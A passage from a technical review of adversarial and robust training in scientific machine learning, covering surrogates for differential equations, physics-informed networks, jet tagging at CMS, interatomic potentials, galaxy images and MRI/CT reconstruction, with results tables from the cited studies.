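Sun's training method starts from a trained surrogate. Each step attacks a batch of inputs, uses the solver to compute the correct solutions for the altered inputs, and updates the surrogate on these pairs. Sun compares this with training on attacks aimed at the other targets and with training on random perturbations.

One of the random baselines tests the fixed-label assumption by pairing each perturbed input with the old solution. On Burgers, this raised the increase in loss that an attack could cause from 0.009 to 0.043, whereas solver-integrated training lowered it to 0.003. On Darcy flow, training with the old solutions did no such harm, perhaps because the random changes there altered the true solution less.

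A separate comparison on Burgers' equation shows more about the value of the attack. Sun tested each surrogate against seven attacks, always measuring the distance from the new solution. The table gives the average squared error under the most damaging attack, in units of 10⁻⁶. The shifted inputs come from different distributions than the training data.

| Further training | Usual inputs | Shifted inputs |
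|---|---|---|
| None | 272.7 | 1,457.6 |
| Attack on change in output | 20.6 | 872.9 |
| Attack on distance from old solution | 30.4 | 934.6 |
| Attack on distance from new solution, no solver gradient | 28.7 | 787.9 |
| Attack on distance from new solution, full gradient | 13.8 | 272.3 |
| Random changes, new solutions | 6.8 | 769.8 |

On the usual inputs, random changes with correct solutions gave half the error of the full method. Much of the improvement there seems to come from having more solved examples, however they are chosen. The adversarial search has a clear advantage on shifted inputs, where its error is about a third of the next best. In the early image experiments, by contrast with these results, random noise gave almost no protection, possibly because a noisy photograph keeps the same label, while a surrogate learns something new from the recomputed solution of each random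 input.

On Darcy flow, the full method's squared error on unaltered inputs was nearly three times that of training on randomly changed inputs with new solutions. Its error was 14% lower under the strongest attack, but about two to six times as high under each of the seven weaker attacks. Sun reports that the full method was still the most accurate on shifted Darcy inputs.

The Navier–Stokes evidence is weaker because limited computation allowed only six rounds of training. Afterwards, the surrogate had a lower error than the original on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets. Sun didn't train other methods for comparison, so random changes might have worked just as well.

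Time steps make backpropagating through a solver slow and memory-intensive, because the software has to store every intermediate state, or store a few and recompute the rest. On Burgers, one pass through the training data took 178 seconds and 7.2 GB of memory, compared with 11 seconds and 0.3 GB for random changes with new solutions. Recomputing states cut the memory to 0.9 GB but raised the time to about 271 seconds. For Navier–Stokes, Sun estimates 21 hours per pass on one graphics processor, so 500 passes would take 446 days. On Darcy flow, which has no time steps, including the solver's gradient added only about 10% to the training time.

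Many existing solvers can't supply a gradient. Estimating one by changing each input value separately would take 131,072 solver runs per attack step on a 256 by 256 grid, so leaving the gradient out is the practical choice, and it still helps a little. After equal training time on Burgers, the average relative error on shifted inputs was 4.3% for training on the change in output, 4.0% without the solver's gradient and 2.3% with it. The approach needs only a reference calculation that gives the correct answer at the new input, so it can also be used outside differential equations, for example where the energy of an altered molecule can be calculated.

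### Using the equation in place of the solver

Using the residual avoids the need for the solver. The residual of the correct solution is zero for every input, so ordinary adversarial training has a fixed target again, even though the solution itself changes.

Huang and colleagues use this in StablePDENet, a method for physics-informed neural operators. PGD searches for a change δ to the input a that most increases the residual, including the boundary and initial conditions. The weight update lowers the residual at the altered input, together with a penalty on how much the residual changed:

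‖r(a + δ) − r(a)‖² / ( ‖δ‖² + τ ),

where r is the residual and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In the one-input example, the equation u/3 = x has the solution 3x, and a proposed answer u has the residual u/3 − x. When the input rises by 0.1, the residual of the surrogate 3.1x changes by 0.0033, which gives a penalty of about 0.001. The residual of the surrogate that always returns 3 changes by 0.1, which gives a penalty of about 1. This penalty therefore favours the surrogate that follows the solution, whereas a penalty on the change in output would have favoured the constant surrogate.

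The search adds little computation. In most of the experiments, the software trains on unaltered inputs for 5,000 updates, then generates one attacked batch with 40 PGD steps and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates. A run of 50,000 updates therefore needs only 45 attacked batches.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network: ordinary physics-informed training, adversarial training on the residual alone, and StablePDENet with the added penalty. They tested each on the heat, Burgers, Poisson and Helmholtz equations, the last of which describes waves of a fixed frequency. The table gives relative errors, measured against solutions recomputed for the perturbed inputs.

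| Equation | Input | Ordinary | Adversarial | StablePDENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Clean | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Heat | Perturbed, limit 0.05 | 54.0% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Poisson | Clean | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Poisson | Perturbed, limit 0.05 | 790.8% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Burgers | Clean | 6.4% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Burgers | Perturbed, limit 0.05 | 43.4% | 15.1% | 9.6% |
| Helmholtz | Clean | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
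| Helmholtz | Perturbed, limit 0.05 | 34.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The adversarially trained networks lost some accuracy on clean inputs for the heat and Burgers equations but gained on the other two equations. Their errors on perturbed inputs are probably too low, because Huang and colleagues built every perturbation against the ordinary network and reused it on the other two networks, which therefore faced only a transfer attack. The attack also maximised the distance from the solution for the original input. The results show that StablePDENet withstands perturbations that ruin an ordinary network, but not how it would handle the perturbations that would harm it most.

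Huang and colleagues also measured how closely each network's response to a perturbation matched the true solution's. On the Poisson equation, the solution moved by 0.008 per unit of perturbation, while the ordinary network moved by 9.7, more than a thousand times as much. StablePDENet moved by 0.029, and its movement differed from the correct one by 0.026. A network that ignored the perturbation would have been closer, with an error of only 0.008. The same was true on the heat equation. In these tests the attacker could change each grid value separately, which allows fine ripples in the input. Both equations smooth out such ripples, so the correct response is close to zero. On the Burgers and Helmholtz equations, StablePDENet matched the solution's response better than a network that ignored the perturbation would have.

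### When a small residual hides a wrong solution

Training on the residual works only to the extent that a small residual implies a small error. For a linear equation, the error is the residual multiplied by the inverse of the equation's operator. In the example u/3 = x, that inverse is 3, so a residual of 0.033 means an error of about 0.1.

For some equations the inverse is enormous. On an interval of length 1 with fixed ends, the Helmholtz equation is

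−u_xx − κ²u = f,

where f is the driving force and κ sets the frequency. A residual shaped like the wave sin(3πx) produces an error of the same shape, multiplied by 1/((3π)² − κ²) and ignoring the sign. At κ = 3.5π this factor is 0.031. At κ = 3π + 0.1, close to resonance, it is 0.53, so the same residual hides an error 17 times as large. At κ = 3π exactly, anyone can add any multiple of sin(3πx) to a solution without changing the residual at all.

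The true solution is sensitive to the input near resonance, so a good surrogate should be equally sensitive. At κ = 3π + 0.1, StablePDENet's measured sensitivity was 0.514, and the exact value was 0.528.

Nonlinear equations can have several solutions. Suppose the equation is u² = x and the solver returns the positive root. At x = 1, a surrogate that returns −1 has a residual of zero and an error of 2. Huang and colleagues prove that a small residual does imply a small error if the surrogate is already close enough to the right solution. Their limit is

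error ≤ residual / ( β − Lρ/2 ), provided that Lρ < β.

β is the least amount by which the residual changes per unit change in the solution, L measures how quickly that rate varies, and ρ is the surrogate's largest error anywhere. In the example, β and L are both 2. A surrogate that returns 1.1 has a residual of 0.21, and with ρ = 0.1 the formula limits its error to 0.111, just above the true 0.1. For the surrogate that returns −1, ρ is 2 and the condition fails. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the error. Huang and colleagues present their theorem as motivation for the method rather than as a certificate for any trained network.

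Sun adds the practical objection that many neural operators return only the final state of a flow, while the residual for Burgers or Navier–Stokes contains a rate of change over time, which can't be computed from a single state. Sun could therefore test residual-based training only on Darcy flow, where an attack increased the loss about 2.3 times as much as it did under solver-integrated training. The residual-based training Sun tested corresponds to the original version of StablePDENet, which lacked the sensitivity penalty, so the result doesn't show how the current version would compare.

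### Searching for the worst residual

An average can also hide a large residual in a small region. Such regions take up almost no volume in high dimensions. A cube with sides of 0.1 fills only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a unit cube in 100 dimensions, compared with a tenth in one dimension. *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which give the lowest expected cost of steering a random process from any starting state. It proved that for at least some of these equations in eight or more dimensions, the usual mean squared residual can be arbitrarily small while the solution is arbitrarily wrong. Its guarantee that a small loss implies an accurate solution requires higher powers of the residual, which give more weight to its peaks, and the power needed grows with the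 dimension.

They therefore minimise the largest residual instead of the average:

min over u of [ max over x in the domain of |residual at x| + λ · max over the boundary of |boundary residual| ].

Each update starts from random points, moves each one 20 times in the direction that raises its squared residual, then trains the network on the moved points. On a control problem with a known solution, this cut the relative error from 3.47% to 0.27% in 100 dimensions and from 6.74% to 0.95% in 250. Three other changes to physics-informed training, which all kept the mean squared residual, hardly helped in 250 dimensions.

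The search seems to matter, because raising the residual to a higher power didn't work. With the eighth power, the error in 100 dimensions was 54%, and with the sixteenth it was 113%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Their own method is also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the step size from 0.05 to 0.2 raised the error from 0.27% to 8.8%, which is worse than ordinary training. They also gave every method the same number of updates, although each of theirs takes much more computation because it includes 20 search steps.

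This is adversarial training in form, but it serves a different purpose. The search can move points anywhere in the space-time domain, rather than only within a small perturbation set, and it does not alter any measurements. The result is a more accurate solution to one fixed problem, but it does not show how a surrogate would respond to a noisy initial state.

Other methods share this purpose. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use PGD to find where a network's residual peaks and add training points there. Their method, which Sun calls WbAR, targets solutions with sharp fronts, several peaks or detail at very different scales, which ordinary sampling can easily miss. *RAMS* (2025) extends the idea to neural operators by moving whole input functions towards higher residuals, and reports better accuracy from the same number of training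 samples. Sun notes that when the operator learns from solved examples, a solver can label the inputs that *RAMS* selects. The residual then only determines where to train, and training no longer has to treat a small residual as evidence of a correct solution.

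## Can robust training help when the threat is imperfect simulation or an unusual input?

Particle physicists use adversarial training even though nobody is trying to fool their classifiers. The classifiers learn from simulated collisions but must sort real ones, and the simulation is never exactly right. Unlike attacks, simulation errors don't depend on the network, so training against the worst change might not protect against the errors that occur.

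### Learning from simulated collisions

When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, they produce quarks and gluons that turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Jet tagging means working out what kind of quark or gluon started a jet. Physicists particularly want to find jets from bottom quarks, because Higgs bosons often decay into bottom quarks. A particle that contains a bottom quark travels a short distance before it decays, so some tracks in the jet start away from the collision point. The impact parameter measures this displacement. It tends to be positive in bottom jets and is spread fairly evenly around zero in jets from light quarks.

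Developers train jet-tagging algorithms on simulated jets because a simulation records each jet's true origin, which is unknown for real jets. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways the simulation can be inaccurate. The theory of the collision and the description of how quarks turn into particles are both approximate, and the simulated detector may be aligned or calibrated differently from the real one.

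Physicists correct for this with scale factors. If a tagger finds 73% of bottom jets in simulation but only 60% in real collisions, the factor is 60/73, or 0.82. The factor corrects the expected number of tagged jets, but it doesn't recover the jets that the tagger missed, and it has its own uncertainty.

### Training on shifted jets

Stein and colleagues used 11.5 million simulated jets and a small network with 184 inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. During training, they replaced every jet with a version altered by the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.01. They tested with ε = 0.05 but never changed an input by more than a quarter of its value. They also left whole-number inputs, such as the number of tracks, unchanged. Even at ε = 0.05, the histograms of the inputs changed by less than the 10% to 20% by which simulation and real data typically disagree.

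The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that the tagger gives a randomly chosen bottom jet a higher score than a randomly chosen light jet. On unaltered jets, the AUC was 0.946 with and without adversarial training. The attack reduced it to 0.883 for the network without adversarial training. For separating charm jets from light ones, the two networks scored 0.757 and 0.759 on unaltered jets, and the attack lowered performance by 8.2% with adversarial training and 21% without.

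The attack on the ordinary network mostly moved light jets towards positive impact parameters and bottom jets towards negative ones, the opposite of the physical pattern. Against the adversarially trained network, it moved jets in both directions about equally. Stein and colleagues take this as a sign that this network's loss is nearly flat around each jet.

The test used the same weak, single-step attack as the training. The altered jets are also physically odd because the attack shifts each input separately. Some inputs describe single tracks and others are totals calculated from those tracks, so after the attack the totals no longer match the tracks. An error in the simulated tracks would change the totals too.

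*Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (Stein, 2023) calls the worst-case shift unphysical, because neither nature nor the simulation depends on which network will tag the jets. *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022), a talk for CMS, one of the large experiments at the collider, reports more relevant tests. It compares the two networks on simulated jets with random noise, with every input shifted up, with every input shifted down, and with perturbations built against another network. The adversarially trained network was more robust in all four cases.

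### What real collisions show

The same talk reports a test on DeepJet, an established CMS tagger with 613 inputs. In simulation, adversarial training now had a small but visible cost on unaltered jets. These are the AUCs:

| Jets to separate | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, unaltered | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom from light | 0.963 | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
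| Charm from bottom | 0.897 | 0.722 | 0.884 | 0.817 |
| Charm from light | 0.774 | 0.577 | 0.763 | 0.649 |

Stein then ran both versions on real collisions, without any attack, and compared their score distributions with those in simulation. He measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The nine comparisons covered three scores in each of three samples, which were rich in light, charm or bottom jets.

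Adversarial training reduced the divergence between data and simulation in seven of the nine comparisons. In the light-jet sample, the divergence fell by 51% to 84%. In the other two samples, four values fell by 5% to 39%, but the divergence for the score that separates charm from bottom rose by 31% in one sample and 19% in the other.

This is the best evidence that the method helps with real simulation errors, but it measures agreement between simulation and data rather than accuracy. A tagger that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly and be useless. Agreement can also get worse for a good reason. In the charm sample, the adversarially trained tagger found more charm jets in real data than in simulation, whereas the ordinary tagger found fewer. Stein gives no uncertainties for the nine values. The comparison also lacks a tagger trained with random noise, which would show whether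 the worst-case direction matters or whether any disturbance would work as well.

The right strength of attack seems to depend on the type of jet. An ε of 0.01 was nearly perfect for light jets, but Stein describes it as on the edge of over-correction for charm jets. Stein's 2023 paper also acknowledges the view that adversarial methods can hardly deal with errors in the underlying theory, such as differences between simulation programs.

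In a study of Higgs decays, Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2024) were also concerned that classifiers rely on artefacts of the simulation. In *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, they tried four attacks, some on the inputs and some on the network's weights. They report that generalisation improved significantly, but that the approach required more computation.

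### Does CMS use it?

CMS now uses adversarial training. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) describes two taggers trained this way, RobustParT and its successor UParT, and dates the second version of UParT to the start of data taking in 2024. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (2026) confirms that the new taggers are in use. A doctoral thesis, *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), claims the first adversarially robust algorithm in the official reconstruction software of any high-energy particle detector.

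These taggers no longer train on the fast gradient sign method, which does not account for how much each input matters. The thesis introduces an attack that keeps the relative sizes of the gradients. If the gradient is 4 for one input and 0.1 for another, dividing by the gradient's length gives shifts of about ε and 0.025ε. Sarkar (2024) describes a variant of this attack for UParT.

CMS has still set performance records with robust training. When the taggers are allowed to mistake one in a thousand other jets for a bottom jet, the second version of UParT finds 73.4% of bottom jets, compared with 70.6% for ParticleNet, 68.7% for RobustParT and 66.7% for DeepJet. When they are allowed to mistake one in a hundred, however, RobustParT finds slightly fewer bottom jets than DeepJet, 81.7% against 82.8%. These figures come from simulation. The taggers also differ in design and training data, so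 the figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Sarkar's evidence that UParT is robust likewise comes from attacks, not real collisions. CMS still calibrates its taggers, and Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, calls scale factors essential.

CMS has trained an algorithm for identifying tau leptons on both simulated and real collisions. A second network is trained to tell the two apart, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. This method, known as domain adaptation, is also called adversarial, but the adversary is a network and no input is altered. Developers don't have to guess what the simulation gets wrong, but the classifier can learn only from differences that appear in the real collisions used for training.

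### Errors that the usual checks would miss

Physicists validate a simulation mainly by comparing the histogram of each input, and the correlation between each pair of inputs, with real data. A simulation can pass both checks and still be wrong.

Suppose an event has three features, each +1 or −1, whose product is +1 for signal and −1 for background. If all the allowed combinations are equally likely, then in both classes every feature is +1 half the time and no two features are correlated. Reversing the sign of the first feature in every event turns signal into background and background into signal, without changing any single-feature histogram or pairwise correlation.

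Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, built an attack called CONSERVAttack to look for changes of this kind. Most attacks limit the change to each input, but this one limits the change to the whole dataset. For each feature of an event, it uses the sign of the gradient to choose a direction, tries shifts of several sizes, and keeps the one with the lowest value of

α · D + β · Δ.

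D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the old and new histograms, and Δ is the change in the table of correlations relative to the table's overall size. The attack can skip a shift that takes either value above a set limit. It normally makes no further changes to an event once the classifier gets it wrong.

Bechtle and colleagues tested small networks on two simulated tasks. One separates Higgs events from background using 30 features, and the other separates jets from pairs of top quarks and pairs of W bosons using 87. Over ten runs, the attack changed the predicted class of 89% of events in the Higgs task and 67.5% in the jet task.

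They describe the changes as within the expected uncertainties, but judge this by looking at the plots and set no threshold for significance. In the jet task, Δ averaged 0.182. With 87 features, that means a typical correlation moved by at least 0.02. Chance would move a correlation by only about 0.003 in a sample of 100,000 events, so a formal test on a sample that large could probably detect the change. The attack may still go undetected in practice, because physicists already accept some disagreement between simulation and data.

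A stricter version also preserves non-linear relationships between pairs of features. It fooled the Higgs classifier less often, but the calculation is so slow that the test was limited to 1,000 adversarial events. The ordinary version also became less effective when limited to that number.

### A bound on the uncertainty, and two ways to lower it

Bechtle and colleagues propose using the share of fooled events as an upper bound on the error that unknown simulation faults could cause. If the share is no larger than the uncertainties physicists have already identified, they don't need to add another. If it is larger, they should look for an overlooked source of error or include an extra uncertainty.

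The bound can be far too high, because a real fault is unlikely to push every event towards a mistake. It can also be too low, because a better search might fool more events, and Bechtle and colleagues expect that stronger versions of their attack are possible. The share of fooled events is also not the same as the error in a measurement, because the total count stays the same if a fault moves as many events into the signal as out of it.

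They tried two ways of lowering the share of fooled events, and tested both mainly on adversarial events built against other copies of the network. The first was to retrain the network over ten rounds, adding new adversarial events to the training data. In the Higgs task, this cut the share from about 70% to 20% on average, or to 15% with the best round of each run. The second, which they adopted in their proposed workflow, was to train a separate detector on altered and unaltered events. After they removed the events it flagged, only 5% to 8% of the adversarial events still fooled the classifier.

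The detector has the better figure, but it may be less useful against real errors. It learned to recognise the traces of one attack, and a fault in the simulation could leave different ones. The lower bound is valid only if the unknown faults resemble CONSERVAttack. The detector also discards good events, and at strict settings in the jet task it kept about 80% of the unaltered ones. Retraining keeps every event and changes how the classifier responds, so it might help with faults the attack didn't produce, although it can reduce accuracy on unaltered events. Neither defence was tested against an attack designed to get around it. Such a test matters less here than in security, but it is still needed to support a claim about the worst case.

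To check directly whether real events look like adversarial ones, Bechtle and colleagues ran the detector on CMS collisions from 2012, which were not used to train it, and it accepted them about as often as simulated events. They conclude that adversarial events alone probably can't explain why classifiers do worse on real data than in simulation. At least for this attack, the worst-case error doesn't seem to resemble the usual error in simulation.

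The detector also flagged some unaltered simulated events in two, three or four of ten runs, which happened more often than it would if its errors were independent between runs. Bechtle and colleagues suggest that these events share properties with adversarial ones. But the events may simply be difficult ones that any detector trained on similar data would get wrong.

Adversarial events can also serve as extra training data. When Bechtle and colleagues cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, adding adversarial events raised the AUC on unaltered events by about one percentage point.

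### Molecules that a model has not learned

In chemistry, a model's own errors can lead it to unusual inputs. An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. A molecular dynamics program uses the forces to move the atoms, typically in steps of about a femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are far too slow for this, so researchers train a neural network on a limited number of these calculations.

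If the network gets a force wrong, the atoms move to an arrangement less like its training data, where its next prediction may be worse. After enough steps, the simulated molecule can fall apart. Xiang Fu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a low average error in the forces doesn't guarantee a stable simulation.

In 2021, Daniel Schwalbe-Koda, Aik Rui Tan and Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli used an adversarial search to find such arrangements before a simulation reaches them. They trained several networks on the same data and looked for a change δ to the atoms' positions x that maximises

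exp( −E(x + δ) / kT ) · (variance of the predicted forces at x + δ).

E is the average energy that the networks predict, and kT is a temperature expressed as an energy. The variance is large where the networks' predictions differ widely, which suggests that they lack training data there. The first factor is small for arrangements with so much energy that the molecule would almost never reach them.

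As a made-up example, suppose arrangement A has an energy 0.05 electronvolts above the lowest and a force variance of 1, while B has an energy 0.5 electronvolts above the lowest and a variance of 100. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so A scores about 0.15 and B less than a millionth, and the search selects A. If kT is raised to 0.25 electronvolts, A scores 0.8 and B scores 13.5, and the search selects B. The temperature sets how unusual an arrangement may be, much as ε limits how far a photograph may be altered.

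The researchers then compute the true energy and forces at the arrangements they find, add them to the training data and retrain. The attack by Sun calls the solver at every step of the search, whereas this one uses the disagreement between networks instead and needs the computationally intensive calculation only at the end.

They tested the method on ammonia, whose nitrogen atom can flip from one side of the molecule to the other; alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used to model proteins; and a molecule inside a zeolite, a porous mineral. They reported that retraining made the potentials more reliable in simulations, and that the search found weak spots with fewer reference calculations than running simulations did.

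The worst case is closer to a real error in atomic simulation than in jet tagging, because the simulation follows the forces the network predicts. If the network wrongly assigns a low energy to a strange arrangement of atoms, the atoms will tend to move towards it. The main weakness is using disagreement between networks as a stand-in for error, since networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer. In 2023, Tan and colleagues compared groups of networks with less computationally demanding ways of estimating uncertainty from a single network. No method was best in every case, but the groups did better at generalisation and at making potentials robust.

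Maksim Kulichenko and colleagues took a related approach in 2023. They added an energy term that pushes a running simulation towards arrangements on which the networks' predictions disagree. The simulation reaches them by a continuous path, which makes it less likely to produce one that the molecule could never adopt.

### Noisy pictures of galaxies

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape, using images that contain noise, faulty pixels and compression errors. In *DeepAdversaries* (2022), Aleksandra Ćiprijanović and colleagues tested a classifier on simulated telescope images that they altered in two ways. They raised the level of observational noise, and they used a one-pixel attack to represent errors in data processing. The attack searches for the single pixel and value most likely to change the classifier's answer.

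A network trained on clean images failed on noisy ones, and changing one pixel easily altered its classification. Domain adaptation, which trains the network to represent clean and noisy images similarly, raised accuracy on noisy images by up to 23%. It also made an image and its misclassified one-pixel version up to 2.3 times as far apart in the network's internal features.

A telescope can produce one bad pixel, but the attack picks the most damaging one. It therefore shows that a harmful fault is possible, but not how often one would happen. To estimate that, a developer would have to place faults at random, at the rate the instrument produces them. The noise test is closer to real conditions, and the training that helped with it used examples of the noise itself instead of a worst-case search.

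Ćiprijanović and colleagues later applied domain adaptation to real images from two different sky surveys. In 2023, Sneh Pandya and colleagues instead built networks whose answers stay the same when a galaxy image is rotated or reflected. Real galaxies can appear at any angle, and rotating the image doesn't change the correct answer. These networks were less sensitive to one-pixel changes than an ordinary network of the same construction, and the best of them lost less than 6% accuracy on images with 50% noise.

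## Does robust training make image reconstruction and weather forecasting more stable?

Medical imaging software reconstructs an image from scanner measurements that are noisy and often incomplete. Robust training can make a learned reconstruction method more stable, but it can also remove fine detail from the images.

The training target is simpler in medical image reconstruction than for a surrogate of a differential equation. An error in the measurements doesn't change the patient, so the correct image stays the same, and ordinary adversarial training with a fixed target makes sense.

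### Recovering an image from too few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly the image contains wave patterns of different spacings and directions. Measuring all of them takes a long time, so operators often skip some. In symbols, the measurements are

y = Ax + e,

where x is the image, A is the measuring process and e is the noise. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give a typical case. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, and a scan that takes a quarter of the measurements supplies 16,384 numbers. That leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the measurements at all.

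A reconstruction method therefore needs some assumption about what images look like. Total-variation minimisation, a standard classical method, searches for an image that fits the measurements and varies as little as possible in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A neural network instead learns typical image structure from pairs of measurements and correct images.

### Why fine detail requires amplification

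Suppose an image consists of two numbers, the second representing a detail, and the scanner measures the first at full strength but the second at a hundredth of its strength. The images (1, 0) and (1, 1) then produce the measurements (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which differ by only 0.01. To recover both images, a method has to multiply the second measurement by 100, so a measurement error of 0.01 can make the detail appear where there is none or disappear where it exists. A method that always sets the second number to zero is stable against such errors but never finds the detail.

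This applies to any method, learned or classical. If two images are a distance D apart, their measurements are a distance d apart, and the method may be wrong by at most η on each, then it must amplify some change in the measurements by at least

(D − 2η) / d.

In the example, allowing an error of 0.1 on each image lowers the required amplification only from 100 to 80. Robust training can't avoid this limit, because an attacker who can change the measurements by 0.005 can make both images produce the same measurements, (1, 0.005). Any reconstruction is then at least 0.5 away from one of the two images.

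Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this argument and illustrate it with a simulated brain tumour. Adding the tumour changed the image by 0.4 but the measurements by only 0.0056, a ratio of about 72. They trained a network to recover the image both with and without the tumour. Small changes to the measurements then made the tumour appear in the reconstruction that should have lacked it and vanish from the one that should have shown it. A classical method was stable but missed the tumour.

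They also argue that such failures are not rare, because the damaging changes fill a whole region and random noise can fall within it. Their proof shows only that the probability is above zero, so the failures could still be extremely rare. In their one practical example, they tried 100 random noise patterns on an MRI network and chose the worst by eye, which produced a false dark area in the image.

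### Unstable networks and stable ones

Some instability is unavoidable, as the amplification argument shows, but a network may be more unstable than the problem requires. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken along many lines. They searched for the tiny changes that most altered each reconstruction, added small visible details such as letters and card symbols, and varied the number of measurements. A dash means that the main text describes no result for that combination.

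| Network | Scan used in training | Tiny worst-case change | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of measurements | Severe errors | Recovered | Can't use them |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe errors | Recovered | Better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | Severe errors | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
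| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Clear errors | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | Lost | Much worse image |

Some of the errors looked realistic. After an invisible change to one heart scan, Deep MRI produced a wrong image that a doctor could not easily dismiss as a fault. When Antun and colleagues gave the same altered inputs to classical methods, the images hardly got worse.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained more than 25 networks, adding random noise to the measurements during training, and attacked both the networks and total-variation minimisation. They used PGD to find changes to the measurements, within an L2 limit, that increased the error in the reconstructed image.

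The table compares total variation with ItNet, their best network, which alternates between cleaning up the image and adjusting it to fit the measurements better. Attack sizes are relative to the measurements, and errors are relative to the true image. The errors are averaged over 50 test examples, or 30 for the knee scans.

| Test | Attack size | Total variation, clean | Total variation, attacked | ItNet, clean | ItNet, attacked |
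|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional signals | 6% | 0.0% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 15.3% | 50.9% | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| Pictures of ellipses, MRI | 8% | 0.4% | 20.7% | 1.5% | 19.0% |
| Real knee scans, MRI | 2.5% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

ItNet did better than total variation in all four attacked cases, although some other networks did not. Total variation is designed for images made of flat areas with sharp edges, such as the ellipses, and did slightly better on those under small attacks. At an attack size of 0.5%, its error was 2.5%, compared with 2.8% for ItNet.

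Random noise did much less damage than the attack to both methods. On the ellipses, random noise of 8% produced an error of 2.5% for ItNet and 5.5% for total variation, whereas attacks of that size produced errors of about 20%. Neural networks are therefore not the only methods with a large gap between the worst case and the typical case.

### Why the two studies disagree

Genzel and colleagues suspect that the networks in the earlier study were unstable because their training measurements had no added noise. Developers often create training data by reconstructing an image from a full scan and then discarding some of the measurements. The remaining measurements fit the image exactly, so the network can learn a rule that is accurate only when the fit is perfect.

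To test this, Genzel and colleagues trained ItNet on the digits with and without added noise. When trained without noise, the network's error rose sharply once the attack reached about 15%. In a CT experiment, an attack of only 1% was enough for a network trained without noise to turn barely visible distortions into clear errors.

Noise in the training data matters, but its absence can't explain every failure. Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP was highly unstable even though its training data included random noise. The noise may have been too weak to help, or the network's design may have caused the instability.

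The studies also differed in how they compared networks with classical methods. Antun and colleagues designed each harmful change against a network and then tested the classical method on the same change, so the classical method faced only a transfer attack. Genzel and colleagues attacked each method separately, which is a fairer way to compare worst cases. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, cite earlier evidence that classical methods are about as sensitive as networks.

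When Genzel and colleagues gave total variation the measurements they had altered to mislead ItNet, it produced the same false ellipses, so the attack had effectively put those shapes into the data. In the earlier study, however, the classical methods produced good images from the altered data, so the networks that failed there made avoidable errors.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers judged success. Antun and colleagues showed individual images, while Genzel and colleagues mostly averaged the error over the whole image. A small tumour covers few pixels, so a network could miss one and still have a low average error. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that even the winning networks in a public MRI competition missed some tiny signs of disease.

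The choice of measurements also affects stability. In their main knee experiment, Genzel and colleagues kept about 17% of the measurements, arranged along lines through the centre of the measurement grid. When they switched to the competition's parallel lines, which keep about 23%, attacks produced line-shaped errors in the images from both the network and total variation. Parallel lines leave some image features almost unmeasured, and by the amplification argument, any method that recovers those features must be sensitive.

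The two sets of results are compatible. Several published networks were less stable than they needed to be, and training with noise can produce a network about as stable as total variation, at least as measured by average error.

A stable reconstruction doesn't protect a classifier that uses it. Genzel and colleagues reconstructed handwritten digits from incomplete measurements and passed them to an ordinary image classifier. Moderate attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero even though the reconstructed digits were still easy to read. This happened whether the digits were reconstructed with total variation or with the networks. A system that diagnoses disease from a scan would need a robust classifier as well as a stable reconstruction.

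### Adding noise instead of searching for an attack

Training on random noise did little for image classifiers, but for reconstruction it can work as well as adversarial training. Krainovic and colleagues compare these two objectives for a method f that reconstructs an image x from measurements y:

adversarial training: min over f of E [ max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² ],

noise training: min over f of E [ ‖f(y + w) − x‖² ].

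Here e is the worst change within the limit and w is fresh random noise. The two objectives provably have the same solution for a simple denoising problem in which the method is linear and the signal has many dimensions and lies in a known part of the input space. The best method discards everything outside that part and multiplies the rest by a number below 1.

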